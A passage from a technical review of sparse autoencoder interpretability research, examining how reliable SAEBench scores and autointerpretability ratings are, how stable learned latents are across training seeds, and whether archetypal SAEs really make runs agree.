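|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The most repeatable probing score was the same to three decimal places after the shuffle. As with the frozen decoders, this is because both kinds of probing, like autointerpretability, depend only on when latents fire. SCR and RAVEL collapsed, as they should have. TPP also fell, but the drop is less convincing because TPP varied so much between runs on the original SAE (standard deviation 0.029).

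This complicates the advice to abandon SCR and TPP. Without them, RAVEL is the only one of the six scores that depends on the decoder directions, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only for Gemma-2-2B. Researchers who want to ablate latents or steer a model with them need to know whether those directions are right, which sae-probes can't measure.

The SAE with random weights still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so learning raised the original's score by only about 0.14.

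### How far the audit reaches

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that some of their scores were noisy because each used only a few labelled concepts. But they argued that SCR and absorption showed clear differences between designs, with Matryoshka SAEs ahead by 30–40%. The audit does not overturn this. On the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, SCR with 20 latents averaged 0.263, so a 30% advantage would be about 0.08, well above the roughly 0.03 needed to rule out noise. SCR at this setting also still correlated positively with the recovery of true directions, and Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing too. The audit casts much more doubt on claims that rest only on small SCR differences, or on SCR and TPP with hundreds of latents removed.

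The audit has limits. Chanin followed scores through training only for SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and used a single training seed for each of the four very different SAEs. Autointerpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so neither could be checked against the artificial features. Artificial activations also may not resemble real ones. SynthSAEBench assumes that activations are sums of sparse directions, which is the hypothesis behind SAEs. A score that fails on such data is hard to trust anywhere, and even a score that passes might still fail on a language model.

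Chanin recommends using more data sets, and more varied ones, as sae-probes does, and training the tests' probes more reliably. For autointerpretability, Chanin proposes replacing the random choice of latents with a reproducible one.

### Who gets a good autointerpretability score?

SAEBench's autointerpretability score looks stable partly because it averages over 1,000 latents. Scores for individual latents can be far less reliable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* by varying the text corpus (four options), the random draw of example passages (five), the model that writes the descriptions (two), and the wording of the descriptions (the original and three paraphrases). They scored roughly 250 latents at a time from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

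The four scores are simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Simulation is the original autointerpretability score, and detection and fuzzing are yes-or-no versions of it. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the latent fires most strongly on the passages that express it clearly.

To measure reliability they used the intraclass correlation:

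reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

It is 1 if each latent always gets the same score, and 0.5 if repeating the test changes a latent's score about as much as switching to another latent would. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when there is no consistency at all. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
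|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Examples drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description made fairly little difference, except in fuzzing, but changing the examples or the corpus made a large difference. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions for Pythia-160M, about nine of the ten latents with the highest detection scores stayed the same between versions. When they drew new examples, the top ten by simulation score overlapped no more than random lists would, typically sharing less than one latent. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" latents for closer study may therefore be picking them largely at random.

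One latent seems to respond to algebra. Its descriptions were nearly identical across all five draws, and its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The passages used for testing probably caused this variation, since the descriptions barely changed.

Some of the effect of drawing new examples may be specific to this experiment. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over all latents moved from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. If examples were drawn independently for each of the more than 200 latents, the differences between draws should nearly average out. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus-8B, with averages similar to those on Pythia-160M. Something shared by all the latents in a draw seems to have shifted the scores, perhaps a seed that selected the same ranks from every latent's list of top passages. A uniform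 shift would lower the reliability figure without changing any rankings, but the rankings changed too, so a uniform shift can't be the whole explanation.

The test sets were also small. A detection score came from ten passages that activate the latent and ten that don't, so it could change only in steps of 0.05. With so many latents and so few possible scores, ties must be common, and which latents enter the top ten can depend on the tie-breaking rule. More passages per latent would probably make the results steadier.

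Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, because a latent can have a clear meaning in one kind of text and rarely fire in another. One latent's description was about bacteria or infections for three corpora and computer viruses for source code, yet its simulation score stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. The corpus also determines which latents researchers can score. Of 258 latents from Pythia-160M that were active on at least one corpus, only 190 were active on all four.

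van der Ben and colleagues then compared these effects with the effect of the SAE's design, using BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU SAEs. The design accounted for at most 3% of the variance in each score, except for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15%. They conclude that differences between papers may reflect the scoring process and not the SAEs. This is a serious problem when two papers use different corpora or description writers. It matters less when one team scores all its SAEs in the same way and averages over many latents, since much of the variation then affects every SAE alike.

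Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and reporting how well the results agree. They suggest a minimum reliability of 0.5 and a top list that overlaps at least twice as much as expected by chance. Comparing the descriptions cannot replace repeated scoring, because descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed. They stress that passing these checks would show only that a score is consistent, not that it measures interpretability.

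### Scoring without written descriptions

Researchers can avoid the effect of a poor description by not using a description at all, as Tian and colleagues did when they measured sensitivity. To measure specificity, researchers could show a language model four passages on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and ask the model to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so a much higher rate would mean the four passages have something recognisable in common.

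Such tests remove any variation that comes from the wording of the description or the model that writes it. The results from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B suggest that this would help fuzzing most, because the choice of passages usually mattered more for the other scores. An odd-one-out test would still depend on which passages researchers drew and from which corpus. It could also be too easy if the odd passage differed in an irrelevant way, such as being in another language. Without a description, researchers would know that a latent's examples belong together but would still have to work out what they have in common.

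## Ninety-six training runs: which features reappear

A perfectly repeatable score still describes only one trained SAE, and an SAE trained from another seed may have quite different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents in one run had a counterpart in the other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and different definitions of a match. The 96-run experiment also shows which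 latents tend to disappear and suggests a reason.

### Matching the latents of two runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run doesn't correspond to latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, and they need a rule for matching them. Nearest-neighbour matching assigns each latent in one run the most similar latent in the other, even if that latent already has a match. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

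Suppose one run has latents A and B, the other has X and Y, and a similarity of at least 0.7 counts as a match:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A and B both have X as their nearest neighbour, with similarities above 0.7, so nearest-neighbour matching finds a counterpart for both. If we start from the other run, X has a match but Y doesn't, so the share of matched latents falls from 100% to 50%. One-to-one matching pairs A with X and B with Y, because those pairs have a total similarity of 1.25, compared with 1.00 for the alternative. The similarity between B and Y is only 0.30, which is too low to count as a match, so half of the latents match in either direction.

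The choice of matching rule makes little difference for real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matches with both. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest neighbours, and when they switched to one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched latents had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

The threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, matters more. It allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but random directions would practically never meet it in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space. The best of 16,384 random directions would typically reach a similarity of only about 0.14 with a given latent. The exact cutoff is still partly a convention. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which used it to compare SAEs of different sizes. When Leask and colleagues added a latent from a larger GPT-2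 SAE to a smaller one, reconstruction tended to improve if the latent's highest similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and to get worse if it was above. They chose 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

### When latents fail to match

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared between two runs only if it has the same partner when latents are matched by encoder directions and when they are matched by decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this definition, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents.

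The share fell when the SAEs had more latents or when more latents could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty had more latents in common than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's hard cutoff may be the cause, since it makes the loss jump and could create more places for training to get stuck.

Unmatched latents can still have a clear meaning. In one run on Pythia-160M, a latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to classify passages with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague description. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for the contrast. Latents that reappeared in more runs had higher autointerpretability scores on average, but anyone who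 trains a single SAE will probably miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have found.

They then compared nine runs and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight runs, the share would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. Some latents must therefore be much more likely to reappear than others.

### A reappearance probability for each latent

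Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this probability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. Every run saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one chosen run, they counted the other runs with a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own:

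estimated reappearance probability = (runs with a match) / 95

A latent that reappears in 71 of the other 95 runs has an estimated probability of reappearing of about 0.75, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.09. With only one other run, the estimate would be either 0 or 1, which could not distinguish a latent that appears in half of all runs from one that appears in nearly all.

The mean over all latents was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (91 or more of the 95 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (4 or fewer). In one of their tables, 52% of latents are stable and 10% are unstable. In another, for nominally the same setting, the figures are 45% and 8%. Between 38% and 47% of latents therefore belong to neither group, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe relatively few as falling in between. To fit the overall mean of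 0.75, these latents must reappear in roughly 60% of runs on average. Most of the paper's comparisons leave these latents out.

The design of the SAE made a considerable difference:

| SAE | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
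| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one set of latents to work at several levels of sparsity. The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well, so choosing an SAE by stability alone would mean accepting worse reconstruction.

As the training text grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The share also varied widely between models. It was 1.3% at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents, and 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M with 65,536 latents.

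### Why 30% and 0.75 are not comparable

It is tempting to explain the gap by pointing out that one number is a share and the other a probability, but this isn't the reason. The mean reappearance probability equals the share of latents that match in another run, averaged over 95 comparisons. The real differences are in what the researchers compared:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
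|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of a feedforward layer | Residual stream |
| Latents per SAE | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Requirement for a match | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | Decoder similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Result | 30% | About 75% |

The stricter requirement must lower the first number somewhat, because two latents that add the same direction to the reconstruction but respond to different inputs match only under the looser rule. Someone would have to apply both rules to the same SAEs to separate the effect of the rule from that of the model.

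The 30% figure also doesn't mean that the other 70% of latents are unstable in the sense of the GPT-2 experiment, because a latent that appears in half of all runs will be missing from the second of two runs half of the time.

### What unstable latents contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by setting random selections of latents to zero and measuring how well the SAE could still reconstruct GPT-2's activations. Stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so removing equal numbers would make the stable ones look more important just because they fire more often. The researchers therefore removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which removed about 1.6 times as many latent activations from the unstable group as from the stable group.

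Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed explained variance. When Gerasimov and colleagues put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2, the model's next-token predictions got only modestly worse. Removing a quarter as many stable latents worsened both measures much more.

This is roughly what one would expect from how SAEs learn. If a latent contributes a lot to the reconstruction, a wrong direction raises the loss substantially, and training will tend to correct it in every run. If it contributes little, many directions give about the same loss, and which one the SAE learns can depend on the seed. The result also rests on averages over ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues found that removing an image-classifier neuron could ruin accuracy on one class while hardly changing overall accuracy, and an unstable latent that fires on one token in 500 could likewise matter a lot on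 that token.

Gerasimov and colleagues used SAEBench's autointerpretability test, with 14 test passages per latent, and found perfect scores about 4.5 times as often among stable latents as among unstable ones. The two groups also respond to different things. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

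Stability also passed a test that autointerpretability had failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable and most were unstable over a wide range of thresholds, although many still had high autointerpretability scores. A high share of stable latents is therefore some evidence that the SAEs have found structure the model learned in training. The evidence would be stronger if other random models gave the same result.

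### Different axes for the same plane

When a latent fails to reappear, the other run may have missed that part of the activation space, or it may have covered it with different directions. Suppose that some of a model's activations vary within a plane, like positions on a map. One run might learn the axes east and north, and another north-east and south-east. A point 3 km east and 1 km north of the origin can also be reached by going about 2.8 km north-east and then 1.4 km south-east. Both descriptions are complete, and the data may give no reason to prefer one.

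In this example each axis has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, so the two runs would barely count as matching. But latent activations can't be negative, so two latents can reach only part of the plane. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reach all of it. If a second run has the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees, each latent has a similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so none of them match even though both runs have found the same plane.

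Gerasimov and colleagues argue that something like this happens in GPT-2. They found that the decoder directions of unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and those of stable latents over about 620. The unstable region is smaller but still much larger than a plane, and some overlap between runs is unavoidable. Even a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the squared length of an average direction.

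The unstable latents lie in a recognisable region in every run, even though their individual directions change. Two results are better evidence of this than the overlap alone. The directions that best summarised the unstable latents in one run summarised those in other runs nearly as well. A simple classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked almost as well on other runs, with an F1 score of about 0.7. Labelling every latent as unstable would score only about 0.2.

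Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with artificial data. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane, and built each sample by adding eight features together. SAEs with different seeds consistently found the 80 unrestricted features. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the space they covered was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

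This only partly fits the explanation. Twenty latents scattered around a plane would almost always include one within 46 degrees of any given direction, so the latents should nearly always match. The 25% match rate suggests that the learned latents also included directions outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one mechanism that can cause instability, and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent.

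If different runs find different useful latents, researchers can combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had a higher autointerpretability score (0.850 against 0.818). The differences between the two SAEs on sparse probing, SCR and TPP were small enough to be noise, if the variation Chanin measured on another SAE is a guide. Some of the new SAE's directions became less reproducible during training, which suggests that less stable directions can help reconstruction.

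### Should independent runs agree?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as an essential test of an SAE. If latents change from run to run, others can't replicate a finding about a particular latent, and researchers have to relabel them all after each training run. Song and colleagues propose measuring consistency by the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, over the best one-to-one matching between latents from two runs. TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations reached 0.80 on this measure.

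This number is an average similarity, so it can't be compared with either of the other two. The average is 0.80 if three quarters of the latents match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2, but it is also 0.80 if every latent has a similarity of 0.80.

Song and colleagues are optimistic partly because of a theorem. Suppose two SAEs both reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly, using k latents at a time, and in neither SAE do two different combinations of at most k latents produce the same activation vector. Then the two SAEs must have the same latents, apart from order and scale. But the guarantee requires k × C² samples, where C is the number of ways to choose k latents. This is about 940,000 samples for 16 latents with three active, and over 10³⁶⁰ for the GPT-2 SAEs with 64 active. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which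 real SAEs don't achieve.

The theorem's condition also fails in the case the subspace account describes. If three features lie in one plane, some combination of two of them equals the third or its opposite, so different sparse combinations can produce the same vector. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a related argument by Bhalla and others (2026) that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of latents, so we should expect different runs to produce different sets.

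Song and colleagues' artificial experiment used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs with the right number of latents and the right k recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. With so few dimensions, even two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs had learned very little about the true directions. On GPT-2, however, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues cite the 30% overlap as a result for standard SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose measured it on TopK SAEs. These findings make it doubtful that TopK is the more consistent choice for real models.

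Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). Their evidence comes mostly from comparing SAEs of different sizes. Adding some latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones improved the smaller SAEs' reconstructions, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. They also trained "meta-SAEs", which break down another SAE's decoder directions the way an ordinary SAE breaks down activations. A latent for Einstein broke down into directions related to scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

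These objections would apply even if every seed gave the same result. Paulo and Belrose report that Leask and colleagues themselves found that over 90% of latents in small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 reappeared with another seed. SAEs of one size can therefore learn mostly the same latents from different seeds, while SAEs of another size learn different ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

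Measuring consistency is worthwhile whether or not a canonical set of latents exists, because if a researcher builds an explanation around one latent, readers should know whether it appears in 5% of runs or 95%. But requiring consistency would be a mistake if it led researchers to discard useful latents or accept worse reconstruction, at least where several sets of latents would work equally well.

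### Agreement on the wrong latent

A feature can also reappear because the same error occurs in every run. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. An SAE could represent them with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine latents, it could have one for each combination, and only one would be active. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution even if the model represents colour and shape separately. The penalty is the same for every seed, so a "blue square" latent might appear in all 96 runs. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how often it appears, but no more evidence that the model uses it.

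*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* found that changing the dataset changed the latents more than changing the seed did. Gerasimov and colleagues fixed both the data and its order, so they tested stability only across different starting weights. Even that test requires different seeds, and Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same one.

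### Stability in a protein model

If stable latents are more likely to be meaningful, researchers could use stability to decide which ones to examine. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Biologists have labelled many properties of proteins, so latents can be checked against known concepts. They used three seeds and measured a latent's stability as its average decoder similarity with its one-to-one partners in the other two runs.

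For each of 35 concepts in each of 21 layers, they picked the latent with the highest F1 score. Among these 735 latents, stability had a rank correlation of 0.51 with F1, but much of that correlation came from differences between kinds of concept. The best latents for particular amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, had an average F1 of 0.84, and 56% of them met a strict definition of a shared latent. The best latents for functions such as binding sites had an average F1 of 0.21, and 15% were shared. Within each kind of concept, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19, so stability was a poor predictor of which latents tracked their concepts better.

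In a separate experiment, Jedryszek and Crook tested stability as a filter. They gave a language model the odd-one-out test for 141 latents, using stretches of protein instead of passages of text. Overall, 17 latents passed, including 9 of the 17 most stable, so choosing latents by stability found ones that passed far more often than choosing at random would.

A simpler measure did at least as well as stability. For each latent, Jedryszek and Crook calculated the share of its activations that fall on its most common amino acid, which requires only one SAE. Of the 17 latents that ranked highest on this measure, 12 passed. The whole ranking had an average precision of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for stability. This comparison probably overstates the simpler measure's advantage. The language model's judgments seem to have depended mostly on which amino acids it was shown, since a rule that used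 only that information was slightly more accurate. The researchers also thought of the measure only after noticing the pattern in the same latents.

Filtering by stability would have removed some of the most interesting latents. Four of them fire where proteins bind zinc, and a fifth fires on a particular histidine in the active site of kinase enzymes. Labels of zinc-binding sites supported the first four descriptions, and a match with the short amino-acid sequence typical of that active site supported the fifth, but all five had a stability of only 0.21 to 0.41. Jedryszek and Crook checked whether the other runs had represented the same information with different axes, and found no sign of it. The latents that fire together with these five covered less similar spaces from run to run (0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those for amino acids did (0.36). Evidence from five latents and one way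 of grouping them is not conclusive, but shared subspaces do not seem to explain this case. The other runs may have used their 2,048 latents to represent other things.

Broad detectors of single amino acids reappeared most reliably across the runs. For each of the 18 amino acids with more than one specific detector at layer 20, the one that caught the most instances was stable. Jedryszek and Crook note that SAEs find latents of this kind even in a protein language model whose weights have been shuffled, so the stability of these detectors doesn't show that Boltz-1 learned anything.

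## Archetypal autoencoders: when agreement is built in

One possible way to make an SAE's latents depend less on its seed is to restrict where their decoder directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, required each direction to lie close to a weighted average of representative data points. On the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.54 to 0.93. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the archetypal runs all began with the same decoder directions, so they agreed perfectly before training started. With different starting directions, archetypal SAEs ended up less alike than ordinary ones.

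### Directions made from data

The method adapts archetypal analysis, a technique from the 1990s that describes data as mixtures of a few typical examples. Fel and colleagues first sort a network's activations into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm, and take the average of each cluster, its centroid. The centroids then stay fixed. During training, the SAE learns how to mix them:

decoder direction = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + shift

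The c's are the centroids. The weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a direction might be 70% "rabbit ears from the side" and 30% "rabbit ears from the front". The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The shift lets a direction leave the hull, but only by a limited distance. Fel and colleagues added the shift because centroids are averages and miss the most extreme activations, which an SAE may need for accurate reconstruction. The encoder can come from any ordinary SAE, such as TopK.

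The researchers expected tying decoder directions to data to produce better latents, for two reasons. An ordinary SAE can point a decoder direction anywhere, and *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), an article for general readers, describes the results as "floating" directions that small changes in training can easily move. The researchers also worried that a direction unlike any real activation might not engage any real mechanism in the network.

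Fel and colleagues tested the method on five vision models, with 32,000 centroids and ImageNet photographs. They measured stability as Song and colleagues do, by the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. These are their results for SAEs with 2,000 latents on DINOv2, alongside convex NMF, an older method that also builds its directions from data points:

| | Explained variance | Similarity between runs | Cosine distance to nearest real activation |
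|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Archetypal SAE, with shift | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.060 |
| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 | 0.087 |

The archetypal SAE seemed to combine the accuracy of an ordinary SAE with the stability of the older method.

The archetypal SAE also did well on two tests that don't involve seeds. One compares the decoder directions with the directions a classifier uses to recognise each class. With 32,000 latents, the average similarity between a class and its closest latent rose from 0.17 to 0.56 on ConvNeXt and from 0.31 to 0.62 on ResNet50. The gain depended on the settings, though. With 512 latents on ConvNeXt and the same limit on the shift, the archetypal SAE scored lower than the ordinary one (0.12 versus 0.17).

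The other test used collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a latent that detected it. Archetypal SAEs with a shift averaged 94–96% accuracy, and TopK SAEs averaged 81–83%. A latent that never fired would be right 56–80% of the time, depending on the size of the set. The TopK SAEs had therefore learned less than their scores suggest, and the improvement over them is substantial.

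### Agreement before training

In the published code, the weights start as an identity matrix, so each decoder direction starts exactly at the centroid with the same index. If two runs use the same centroids, their decoders are identical before training. The paper defines stability as agreement across different initialisations, but in the archetypal runs only the encoder's starting weights differed, and these affect the decoder only through training.

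Brzozowski and Chung compared this with the practice in other studies of stability. Runs can differ in their starting weights, in the order of the training data, or in both:

| Study | Starting decoder directions | Order of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different | Same |
| Song and colleagues | Different | Same |
| Fel and colleagues, ordinary SAEs | Different | Different |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal SAEs | Same | Different |

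The comparison between ordinary and archetypal SAEs therefore changed both the constraint on the directions and their starting values. Fel and colleagues report a similar trend when they changed 5% or 10% of the data. This would be a harder test for the archetypal SAEs if they also recalculated the centroids each time.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, meaning that two runs agree at the end, from what they call stabilization, meaning that runs with different starting points move towards the same solution. Suppose a loss depends on x but not on y. Two runs that start at y = 3 will both end at y = 3, even though the data give no reason to prefer that value. If one run starts at y = 3 and the other at y = −5, they will end with different values of y, but they can reach the same value of x. We need different starting points to find out which values the data determine.

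An extreme case is an SAE with a frozen random decoder, which Korznikov and colleagues used as a baseline. If every run used the same random directions, the similarity between runs would be a perfect 1.00, even though none of the directions were learned. By contrast, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs from different starting weights, so agreement among them is evidence of convergence.

A shared start can't provide evidence that independent searches find the same features. It can still be useful, because descriptions of one run's latents may remain accurate for the next, but researchers can get the same benefit by publishing a trained SAE for others to use.

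Fel and colleagues do offer a mathematical argument for stability, but it is too weak to fill this gap. For k directions inside the hull, they prove that two dictionaries trained on the same data can differ by at most

2√k × ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the data points. For a million activations of length 1, ‖A‖ is 1,000. But no direction inside the hull can then be longer than 1, so two dictionaries can never differ by more than 2√k anyway. The proven limit is a thousand times larger than the greatest difference possible, so it doesn't show that training brings runs together.

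### Starting from different directions

To test for convergence, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160m, each with 4,096 latents, 20 of them active at a time. Throughout training, they measured the distance between the two decoders using nearest-neighbour matching and averaging the cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity).

The archetypal SAEs with a shared start stayed at a distance of 0 throughout training. When Brzozowski and Chung randomised the weights and shifts separately for each run, the archetypal SAEs started about 0.88 apart and were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts ended about 0.17 apart. The archetypal SAEs did converge, so the data had some influence on their final directions, but the constraint seems to have slowed convergence.

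Brzozowski and Chung say the archetypal SAEs converge at roughly half the rate of ordinary ones. That matches the final distances, which are about twice as large for the archetypal SAEs, but it exaggerates the difference in how much the distances shrank. With this many latents in 768 dimensions, random directions should start about 0.87 apart, so the distance fell by about 0.70 for the ordinary SAEs and 0.53 for the archetypal ones, or three quarters as much.

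The random start may also have put the archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage. If the random weights were spread fairly evenly over thousands of centroids, the centroids would largely have cancelled out, leaving every direction's weighted average near the centre of the hull. A fairer test might start each direction at a single centroid, as the original method does, but calculate new centroids for each run. Brzozowski and Chung used the same centroids in both runs even when the weights were random, whereas two research teams might not share them. The Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, the documentation for the method's software, describes users supplying their own reference points, which can be k-means centroids or a sample of activations.

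### The same start without the constraint

A second experiment avoids the problem of choosing a random start. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK SAE the centroids as its starting directions, then let it move them freely. If the archetypal constraint is what makes runs agree, this SAE should be less stable than the archetypal one. They tested it on DINOv2, using the public notebook that Fel and colleagues provide, and on Pythia-160m. Here they matched latents one to one, and lower distances mean closer agreement:

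| SAE and starting directions | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.573 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, centroids | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, centroids | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.570 | 0.914 |

On DINOv2, the shared start alone reduced the distance from 0.433 to 0.068, and adding the constraint raised it to 0.243. The pattern on Pythia-160m was the same but weaker. In these tests, the shared start accounts for the archetypal SAE's entire advantage over the ordinary one, and the constraint makes agreement worse. Brzozowski and Chung also trained an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off, and its results were identical to those in the last row. Removing the constraint turns it into the same model, so this isn't separate evidence.

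The table also shows that a shared start doesn't guarantee perfect agreement. The archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160m began with identical decoders and ended 0.170 apart, whereas in the earlier experiment on the same layer the distance stayed at 0. The two experiments used different text, amounts of training and matching rules, so how much of the initial agreement survives depends on the set-up.

This is good evidence against the original explanation, but it comes from a much smaller experiment that may have tested a weaker version of the method. The DINOv2 data came only from images of rabbits, and the archetypal SAE explained 54% of the variance, compared with 89% in the original study. On Pythia-160m, it explained far less variance than an ordinary SAE, although Fel and colleagues had found almost no difference. Fel and colleagues had also used 32,000 centroids for 2,000 latents on DINOv2,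 while the SAEs in the convergence experiment had one centroid per latent. Brzozowski and Chung took their settings from the public code without tuning them, and acknowledge that other settings or longer training could change the results.

### Vectors far from the origin

Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate problem with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. If all the vectors are far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the angles between them are small even if they differ in every other respect. Brzozowski and Chung compare this to the stars in a distant galaxy, which all appear in nearly the same part of the sky.

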